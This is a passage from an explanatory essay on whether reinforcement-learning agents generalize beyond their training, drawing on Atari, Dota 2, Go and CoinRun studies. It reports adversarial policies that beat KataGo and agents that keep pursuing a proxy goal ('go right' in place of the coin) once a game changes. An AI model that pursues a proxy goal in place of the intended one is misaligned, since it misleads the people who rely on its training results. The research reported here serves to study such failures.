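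Machado and colleagues trained all three programs again from the beginning with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
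| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

The Brute lost more than 60 per cent of its score on every game, and 96 per cent on Asterix. DQN's largest loss was 11 per cent, and Sarsa's was 19 per cent.

The Brute trained with the delays for 50 million frames, so it did not fail because of a change after training. It counts how often each screen follows each action, so even with the delays it could in principle work out the best policy from enough samples. But every delay splits the tree again, and the Brute cannot apply what it learns in one branch to another, so it almost never has enough samples of any branch.

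Milder forms of randomness would not have revealed this. DQN's original tests began each game with a random number of steps in which the player did nothing, and other researchers started games from points reached by a human player. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well with both kinds of randomness, because the game is deterministic after the starting point. The Brute would only need a separate tree for each starting point.

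Neural networks can memorize too. Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Hausknecht and Stone compared two versions of a game-playing network produced by simulated evolution. The version evolved in the deterministic games did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness. The one evolved with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better when the games changed. An observer therefore can't tell from a high score in a deterministic game which kind of policy produced it, even when the player is a network.

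Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard for Atari research and built them into a new version of the Arcade Learning Environment. Soon afterwards, *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) described a widely used Google software package that has sticky actions on by default. The published results for DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, did not use them. When Castro and colleagues ran all four with the new default settings, the scores changed considerably, which they attributed mostly to sticky actions. On Seaquest, C51 was far ahead with the published settings, but IQN led with the new ones. The defaults also changed a few other things, such as whether losing a life counts as the end of a game, so sticky actions may not account for the whole difference in ranking.

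### Episodic control

The learner tested at DeepMind in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) is probably the closest thing anyone has built to Chollet's hashtable. It keeps one table per action. Each entry holds a situation and the highest total reward the learner has ever collected after taking that action there. To choose a move, the learner looks up the current situation in each table and uses the stored number, or the average for the 11 most similar situations if the current one is missing. It then takes the action with the highest result, except that once in 200 moves it acts at random.

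To compare Atari screens, the learner treats each screen of 84 by 84 grey pixels as a list of 7,056 numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table of random numbers, which gives a list of only 64. This *random projection*, which is also common in locality-sensitive hashes, roughly preserves distances, so two screens that look alike pixel by pixel end up close together. Unlike Chollet's version, the learner stores values instead of actions in its lookup tables, and it looks for nearest neighbours instead of using fixed boxes. Each action's table holds up to a million entries, and when it is full the learner throws out the least recently used one.

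Storing the highest total works only if the game involves little chance. Suppose one action always brings 5 points, and another brings 10 points once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise. After one lucky try, the second action's entry stays at 10, so the learner keeps choosing it and averages 0.1 points per try. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They also tried storing the latest total, but that did worse in their early experiments.

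On all five Atari games that Blundell and colleagues tested, the table learned faster at first than three neural-network learners (DQN, an improved DQN and A3C). Networks later overtook it on Q\*bert and River Raid. According to the researchers, the table's games got longer as its play improved, so each game added relatively little new experience, while the networks could apply what they had learned to the later stages.

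The games were deterministic and had thirty starting situations, so many situations recurred exactly. The learner found an exact match in its tables about 60 per cent of the time on Q\*bert, 50 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man, 45 per cent on Space Invaders and 10 per cent on Frostbite and River Raid. Much of its early success on the first three games must therefore have come from plain replay. But repetition alone did not keep the learner ahead of the networks, which caught up on Q\*bert, the game with the most repetition.

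Blundell and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional environment called Labyrinth, where fewer than 0.1 per cent of lookups found an exact match. On one level, where the player collects apples and avoids lemons, the table needed fewer than 3 million frames to play as well as A3C did after more than 40 million. On a maze level with few rewards, the table averaged above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never did. On the simplest level, A3C caught up with the table and then overtook it. These results show that lookup can work without exact repetition, but Labyrinth was a favourable case. Its levels were deterministic apart from where the player started, and they called for simple policies, such as turning until an apple is in view and walking towards it. The similarity rule also mattered, as random projections did worse in Labyrinth than features from a neural network that had learned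 to compress and reconstruct the game's images.

A year later, in *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) ran the random-projection table on 57 Atari games, along with a new learner that learns from rewards which screens to treat as similar. Its neural network turns each screen into a short list of numbers. For each action, the learner finds the 50 nearest stored lists and averages their values, giving closer ones more weight. Training adjusts the network to make this average a better predictor of reward, so screens with similar expected rewards tend to get similar lists even if they look different.

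The percentages below are medians across the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score. Prioritised Replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on the experiences it predicted worst.

| Frames | Random-projection table | Table with learned similarity | DQN | Prioritised Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.8% | 16.7% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 45.4% | 54.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
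| 20 million | 55.9% | 72.0% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 61.9% | 83.3% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

The random-projection table gained only six points from the last 20 million frames, while Prioritised Replay, which uses a network, gained fifty. The table was levelling off well below human skill on the typical game, but the runs ended at 40 million frames (185 hours of play), so it is unclear whether it would have stopped improving altogether.

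Pritzel and colleagues suggest that pixel distance misses small details that decide a game. Pong fits this explanation, because moving the ball by a few pixels hardly changes the picture. After 10 million frames, the random-projection table was losing at Pong by an average of 20 points, where the worst possible loss is 21, and the table with learned similarity was winning by 20. But in Breakout, where the ball is also tiny, the random-projection table scored 86 and the other table only 14, so the explanation is incomplete. The two learners also differ in how they estimate the values they store.

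A program with a learned similarity rule is no longer a lookup learner in Chollet's sense, because a network determines which situations count as alike. Even with that rule, the table's advantage was in how fast it learned. It had the highest median score up to 20 million frames, but by 40 million it had fallen behind Prioritised Replay, which doesn't look up stored situations to choose its moves.

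## Why unlimited play may still miss situations

Play produces only the situations that the players' own moves lead to, so unlimited experience of a game (step 1 of the argument) may not cover the game densely (step 2). In Freeway, the Brute could start any number of games and still hardly ever encountered what happens on the far side of the road.

### The combination lock

Learning theorists study this problem with a toy game called the *combination lock*. The player makes n choices in a row, each between two actions. One action leads to the next choice and the other ends the game. The only reward is one point after the last correct choice. For n = 30, the complete Q table has just 30 rows with two entries each.

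A player who chooses at random gets all 30 choices right about once in a billion attempts (2³⁰). Q-learning does no better at first, because every failed game gives zero reward and leaves the whole table at zero. A random attempt lasts two choices on average, so a simulator running a thousand steps a second would need about 25 days to produce the first success. For n = 60, it would need about 73 million years.

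*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph by Foster and Rakhlin, uses the lock to criticise a common way of exploring, in which the learner usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. This works reasonably well when every choice brings its own reward. It fails badly in the lock, because a learner that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all n actions correctly in a single attempt.

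A learner that keeps track of earlier attempts does not need an exponential number of games. It repeats the choices it knows to be correct, then tries something new at the first choice it is unsure about. If the game ends, the other action must be correct. Each failed game therefore settles one choice, and the learner opens the 30-choice lock by its 31st game at the latest. General-purpose algorithms do something similar by adding a bonus to the value of actions they have seldom tried, which leads them to fill gaps in the table.

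A learner with a resettable simulator can start at each of the 30 choices, try both actions, and learn the whole game from 60 samples. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the stable shapes of molecules, describes another remedy, practising on a lock with one choice, then on one with two, and so on. Even purely random exploration then needs a number of samples that grows only as the cube of the lock's length. For 30 choices and two actions, it needs on the order of 54,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. But somebody has to build the shorter locks and put a reward at the end of each.

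These remedies rely on the learner being able to identify its position. In harder versions of the lock, each position can appear as any of a vast number of screens. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a lock in which far more screens belong to the failed path than to the correct one. A simulator that can start from any chosen screen gives no real advantage there, because the learner has no information about which screens to choose. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a related lock in which restarts land on the correct path part of the time, and the learner still can't find the best policy efficiently. Resets make situations easier to reach, but the learner still has to deal with a very large number of them.

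### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is much like the lock. The player climbs and jumps through a pyramid, looking for keys. Points are rare, and many wrong moves are fatal. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why earlier programs explored such games badly: they could lose the ability to return to a promising place, and their random exploratory moves ruined the return journey. If a path needs 300 exact moves and the program makes one move in a hundred at random, it completes the path only about one time in twenty.

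Their program, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and treats all screens with the same picture as one *cell*. An archive holds every cell that the program has visited, with a saved copy of the simulator's state and the best sequence of moves that led there. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
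2. It returns to that cell by restoring the saved state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored path to an old cell if it has found a better one.

In a combination lock, a program like this would only have to guess the next choice or two from its furthest cell, instead of the whole sequence.

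The archive contains fixed sequences of moves, which would fail under sticky actions, as the Brute's did. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, in which a neural network is trained with sticky actions, using the recorded paths as demonstrations. Training starts near the end of a path, and the starting point moves back towards the beginning as the network improves, so this phase also depends on resets.

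Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells that people had designed, based on the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. A third version explored without resets, using a network that learned to return to a chosen cell by playing.

| Player | Resets | Designed cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
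| Best earlier program | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | yes | no | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | yes | yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore | no | yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Resets are evidently not necessary for beating people at these games, but the version without them scored only about an eighteenth as much on Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison is not entirely fair, since that version was still improving when its training ended. The designed cells made an even larger difference, multiplying the score by about 40 and taking it past the human world record of 1.2 million. This is another case of skill that came from developers' knowledge, here of which features of the screen matter for exploring.

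Plain repetition can achieve very little, as in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for success. PPO, a standard learning method, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames, but it used resets to return to earlier states and hand-designed cells to group similar states.

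"Maximum skill" is also hard to define in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, which has a well-defined reward but no highest score until somebody sets a time limit. The scores above come from games limited to 400,000 frames. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one of their networks often passed 40 million points, and its score seemed able to rise indefinitely.

### When the screen does not show everything

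In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and each team can see only the areas near its own units and buildings. With the same view, a team might do better to attack if the enemy heroes are far away and to retreat if they are waiting just out of sight. If a program picks its actions from a table with one row per view, more samples will only give a more precise estimate of which action is better on average.

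A player's earlier views and actions are evidence about what is hidden now, so the table needs a row for every *history*, the whole sequence of views and actions so far. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In a game with three actions and only two possible views, each step multiplies the number by up to six, so there can be 2 × 10²³ histories after 30 steps. OpenAI's Dota 2 player has at least 8,000 available actions on an average step, so its first ten decisions, which take a little over a second, allow about 10³⁹ sequences of actions. Almost no history would occur twice, and a table of them would have the same problem as the Brute, which also stores histories.

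A shorter record is often enough. The last two screens show which way a drifting ball is moving, and a card player can remember which cards are gone without remembering their order. But either someone who knows the game must design a summary that keeps everything relevant, or the learner must discover one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that learned what to keep in a 4,096-unit memory carried from one step to the next.

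Hidden information also changes the best possible play. A policy that sees only part of the map cannot be expected to do as well as a player who sees all of it, so its maximum score is the best that anyone could achieve with the same limited view.

### What "maximum" means against an opponent

How well a policy does in Dota 2 also depends on the opponent. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, theorists define the best result as the *minimax value*, the highest average result a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, and a player can guarantee it only by choosing at random, with each option equally likely. Chollet's table would have to store probabilities in games like this, because a table with one fixed action loses every round to an opponent who knows the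 entry. One move per position is enough in Go, because the players take turns and see the whole board.

A policy's *exploitability* is how much more than the minimax value the most damaging opponent can win against it. A policy can beat every opponent it has played and still be highly exploitable.

Most game-playing programs practise by *self-play*, against copies of themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a policy that nobody can exploit. In a large game, however, real self-play covers only the tiny fraction of positions that the copies reach. If every copy wrongly rates some plan as bad, none of them will try it often enough to learn the right replies. Another million games between the same copies may teach them very little about that plan.

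### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, Chollet's example of a brittle system, learned Dota 2 by self-play. It played 80 per cent of its training games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions. OpenAI (2019) reported about 45,000 years of play in ten months. Berner and colleagues randomised parts of the game during training, including the heroes and the items they bought, to widen the range of situations.

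OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its developers removed the items that let one player control several units at once. They also scripted some decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items. There are about 4.9 million ways to fill two teams from 17 heroes, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ from 117. OpenAI trained the program for several weeks with pools of up to 25 heroes. It reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for its big match.

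In that match, on 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI Five did not learn from these games. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before the main game had begun. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

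Chollet described the same event very differently, calling the program "very brittle" because "non-champion human players" had found strategies within days that beat it reliably. The results give his view some support. One team won ten games in a row, which can hardly be luck against an opponent that wins 99 per cent of the time. ONE Esports reported that the team avoided group fights, attacked along separate lanes, used invisibility to escape, and bought items for destroying buildings quickly.

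But most of the players who beat the bot were highly skilled. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives an average rating of 6,500 for the 115 people who won a competitive game, and OpenAI equated a rating of 5,000 with the 95th percentile. The bot first lost after 459 games, to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Only a few teams won even two or three games in a row. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots.

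So "reliably" is fair for one team and perhaps a few others, but not for people in general. The two accounts measure different things. The win rate is an average over the teams that happened to play, most of which had no special plan, so it is weak evidence of how the program would do against a team that had found a weakness. For a claim about maximum skill in a zero-sum game, the weakness matters more than the average.

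Self-play may explain the weakness. Berner and colleagues observed that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so playing against copies of itself probably gave it little practice against a team that consistently refused to fight. Brockman also blamed the scripted parts, which training could not change. He thought the program could still learn to deal with invisible heroes.

In any case, OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions, was far below the highest possible skill. Berner and colleagues trained a second network from scratch on the final version of the game for two months, using about a fifth of the computing power. The second network won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it.

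### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so the effects of self-play are easier to isolate. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions it examines.

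Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise had to win by ordinary moves. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this method with a hand-written rule, a new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before the capture.

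The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

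The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

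KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to one of the retrained networks at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new adversary against each resulting system.

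| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
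| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computing power, and the separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. But none of the defences stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

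Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the only opponent has the same strength and the same way of judging positions. They don't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. The two explanations are compatible, because self-play supplied few rings and the networks generalized poorly from those they did see. Even after training on many examples, they failed on variants that humans find no harder. This fits Chollet's picture of learners that generalize only locally and so need a dense sampling of situations, which an enormous amount of practice had not supplied.

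### How steps 1 and 2 need to change

A game supplies unlimited experience only of the situations that players reach in training, so Step 1 should be limited to those situations. Step 2 then holds only under three conditions. The learner must seek out what it has not tried, or be able to restart from any situation. Its table must distinguish between histories when the current view leaves out something relevant. Its training opponents must be varied enough to lead it into the positions that later opponents will choose.

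With more play of the same kind, a learner that never stopped trying random actions would eventually open a combination lock, though it could take millions of years. More play would not help a learner whose table has one row for two situations that need different moves. In Go, the useful extra samples come from new opponents, which take a lot of computing to find. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

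Most of this is consistent with Chollet's wording, because he didn't specify how to obtain the dense sampling. In a small single-player game with no hidden information and a simulator that can be reset, a developer can obtain it by choosing the starting points. In Dota 2 and Go, even thousands of years of self-play left gaps that human players could find and exploit.

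## What happens when the game changes after training

The gaps in Dota 2 and Go appeared within the games the programs had practised. Step 4 of Chollet's argument, that a table with perfect play hardly generalizes, is about situations outside the practised game. Researchers test this step by training a program on one version of a game, changing the game, and comparing the scores.

### A paddle three rows higher

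Suppose the table for the ball game records the ball's height above the bottom of the screen. During training, the paddle slides along the bottom row, so this is also the ball's height above the paddle. After training, a developer moves the paddle up three rows, so every ball reaches it three steps sooner.

How much harm this does depends on which perfect table training produced. While the ball is high, the player has steps to spare, so staying put and moving towards the ball both lead to a catch and have the same value in the Q table. One perfect table may therefore move the paddle at once, while another keeps it still until the last possible moment. Say the ball is falling in column 42 and the paddle is in column 50. The second table returns "stay" until the recorded height is 8, and then returns "left" eight times. In the changed game the ball is by then only five rows above the paddle,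 so the paddle gets only as far as column 45 and misses.

If the ball and the paddle start in random columns, the waiting table catches only about one ball in a hundred, those that start directly above the paddle. The table that moves at once still catches every ball that any player could reach. Both tables had perfect scores in training, so no one could have told them apart by score.

The lookup doesn't reveal the change either, because all three recorded numbers match a stored row exactly and the table returns an action as usual. A nearest-neighbour table could report the distance from the input to the closest entry, and a developer could treat a large distance as a warning, but here the distance is zero. The plain rule has no such check anyway and returns the closest entry however far away it is.

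Any of three things would have saved the waiting table:

- *Coverage.* The table could have recorded the paddle's height as a fourth number, and training could have filled in rows for several heights.
- *A rule that holds beyond the data.* "Start moving when the ball is as many rows above the paddle as it is columns away" works at every paddle height, including heights that never came up in training.
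- *The ability to go on learning.* If training had continued in the changed game, the misses would have corrected the entries.

Coverage and rules can partly replace one another, since a learner needs no rule if it has enough coverage, and little coverage if it has the right rule. If, as Chollet claimed in 2019, deep networks resemble a locality-sensitive hashtable, then they have little besides coverage.

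### New levels of the same game

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns the only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. A generator builds each level from one of about 4.3 billion numbers. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level every time, all for 256 million steps. They then tested the networks, without further training, on levels none of them had seen. They ran the experiment with both the small network that DQN uses and a deeper one from a program called IMPALA.

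The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The amount of practice was the same in every row, so the improvement on new levels came from the variety of training levels. The networks trained on 100 levels had repeated each one far more often than the other networks had. They solved 99 per cent of those levels but failed on a third of the new ones. This supports the modest reading of Chollet's claim. A near-perfect score on a fixed set of levels was very weak evidence of skill on new ones.

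The choice of network mattered as well as coverage. After training on the same 500 levels, the deeper network solved 80 per cent of the new levels and the small one 71 per cent, so the deeper one had learned rules that worked better on new levels. Several training techniques also helped. The most effective was to add randomness to the actions during training, which works a little like sticky actions. This does not always work, as Cobbe and colleagues cite a study of mazes in which sticky actions often failed to prevent memorization.

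The number of levels needed varied a lot between games. In randomly generated mazes, networks trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, networks trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 25,600 levels, they averaged 12.2 on both. With unlimited levels, they reached about 16, more than the networks trained on 100 levels scored on those same levels. Cobbe and colleagues think that easy levels taught the networks skills they could use on harder ones.

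A plain table's entries for one level are no use on another. Networks do better than a plain table on the basic CoinRun test. The deeper network trained on 16,000 levels, about four in every million that the generator can produce, and solved 98 per cent of new levels. An exact-match table would have had no entry for most of the screens in those new levels. A nearest-neighbour table with a good similarity rule might have done better, but Cobbe and colleagues did not try one.

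For Chollet, this is still only local generalization, because the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. The result shows that a network's local generalization can reach much further than the word "hashtable" suggests. But a test of broader generalization has to include something the generator never produces.

### Familiar games with small changes

Some Atari games have built-in modes, which are alternative versions of the same game. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested DQN in modes it had not practised and found evidence that it had overspecialized to the training mode. A lower score in another mode is hard to interpret, however, because that mode may be harder, and a person might do worse in it too.

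Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with this by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. It can freeze an enemy, recolour a paddle or remove a danger, and includes more than 224 variations of 33 games. The researchers took agents trained with sticky actions on the original games for 200 million frames (about 925 hours of play) and ran them on the original and altered games without further training.

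They also recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them, eight or nine per game on average. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Here are the scores before and after the change for seven of the games:

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
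| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite | ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong | opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
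| Seaquest | no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders | shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of them, and the other networks generally lost more.

Pong shows how such a failure can happen. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height almost as well as the ball does. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that agents learned to rely on the opponent's position. Images of which parts of the screen influenced the agent did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the opponent stands still, its position no longer matches the ball's height, and DQN goes from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. The waiting table had the same problem, because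 it also relied on a number that matched the one that mattered throughout training but stopped matching it afterwards.

The comparison with people is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most agents had done badly. Among the other changes, DQN's score did not fall in Breakout when all the blocks turned red, and it roughly quadrupled in StarGunner when the flying enemies stopped moving. The human averages are also very uncertain because there were so few players. For the altered Frostbite, the 95 per cent range runs from about 1,400 to 15,300.

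Everyone played the altered game last, after about half an hour of practice, and no group played the original for a second 15 minutes, so some of the improvement probably came from ordinary practice. Unlike the agents, people could also keep learning during the altered game. The people were beginners with low scores, and after the change DQN still outscored them in Space Invaders, and IMPALA outscored them in Breakout and Pong.

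None of this explains why DQN lost almost 90 per cent of its score when the shields were moved by three pixels. The experiment is good evidence that these networks had learned rules that broke easily. It is weaker evidence about how far they are from human intelligence, which in this paper means the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

Giving the agent a better description of the screen helps. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the game's objects, such as their positions, instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. The most robust kind, which chooses moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30 per cent of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But most rule changes still caused large losses. On a developer-aware measure, part of the credit also goes to the people who chose to describe the games in terms of objects.

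Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *JAXtari* (2026) calls generalization a central challenge for reinforcement learning, and rebuilds Atari-style games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies replacing absolute positions with relative ones, and uses HackAtari variations to test agents trained on 13 games. In the ball game, relative positions would have made the raised paddle harmless, because the ball's height above the paddle is what matters.

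### The coin that moved

A program can keep its skills when a game changes and still score poorly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

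*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent evidently collected many of the coins only because they were in its path. It did not seek them out, and ran past the others.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent still acts capably after the change, but as if it were pursuing a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or moves about uselessly. To make the difference precise, they compare two probabilities for a sequence of moves, τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the average probability of τ across policies that each pursue some possible reward. The second, p_dev(τ), is the average across policies that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization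 occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues calculated both for a small grid in which a player walks to a goal square. When the goal moved and the player walked to the goal's old position, the formula gave a 99.99 per cent probability that the player was pursuing a goal. When the player got stuck because its starting point had moved, the probability was 7 per cent. They say the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger games, so in CoinRun they judged the agent's aim from its behaviour.

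The cause is the same ambiguity that separated the two tables in the ball game. On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Even unlimited practice on those levels would not favour the coin, because an agent that only goes right never loses a point. The failure therefore comes from training levels that never include a case in which the two aims lead to different moves, not from too little practice or a badly defined reward.

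The agent's own estimates of value did not reflect the problem. Like many such programs, it has one network, the *policy*, that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimates also did not match the policy's actions. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave the highest values to the place just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

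When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere in the level. A table with an entry for each situation could not have generalized from that fifth to the rest, so this is another way in which networks do better than tables.

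Agents coped less well with changes in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training reduced the problem, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of cases. The training reward doesn't determine which of these is correct, and a person might reasonably have chosen either.

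Kangaroo, one of the altered Atari games, is a less clear case than CoinRun. The player guides a mother kangaroo to her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When HackAtari removed the monkeys, both agents in the table above scored close to zero. Blüml and colleagues interpret the agents' preference for fighting over rescue as a misaligned goal. But the original game rewarded punching monkeys, so the agents had learned a sound way to get the reward that the designers had defined. They had learned no other way to score once the monkeys were gone.

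The moved-coin result suggests that step 4 is too simple a description of networks. The agent could still jump and avoid enemies in levels where the coin was in an unfamiliar place, which would not be possible with an exact lookup table. Its score still fell because the part of its policy that decided where to go depended on the coin's old position.

### Learning after the change

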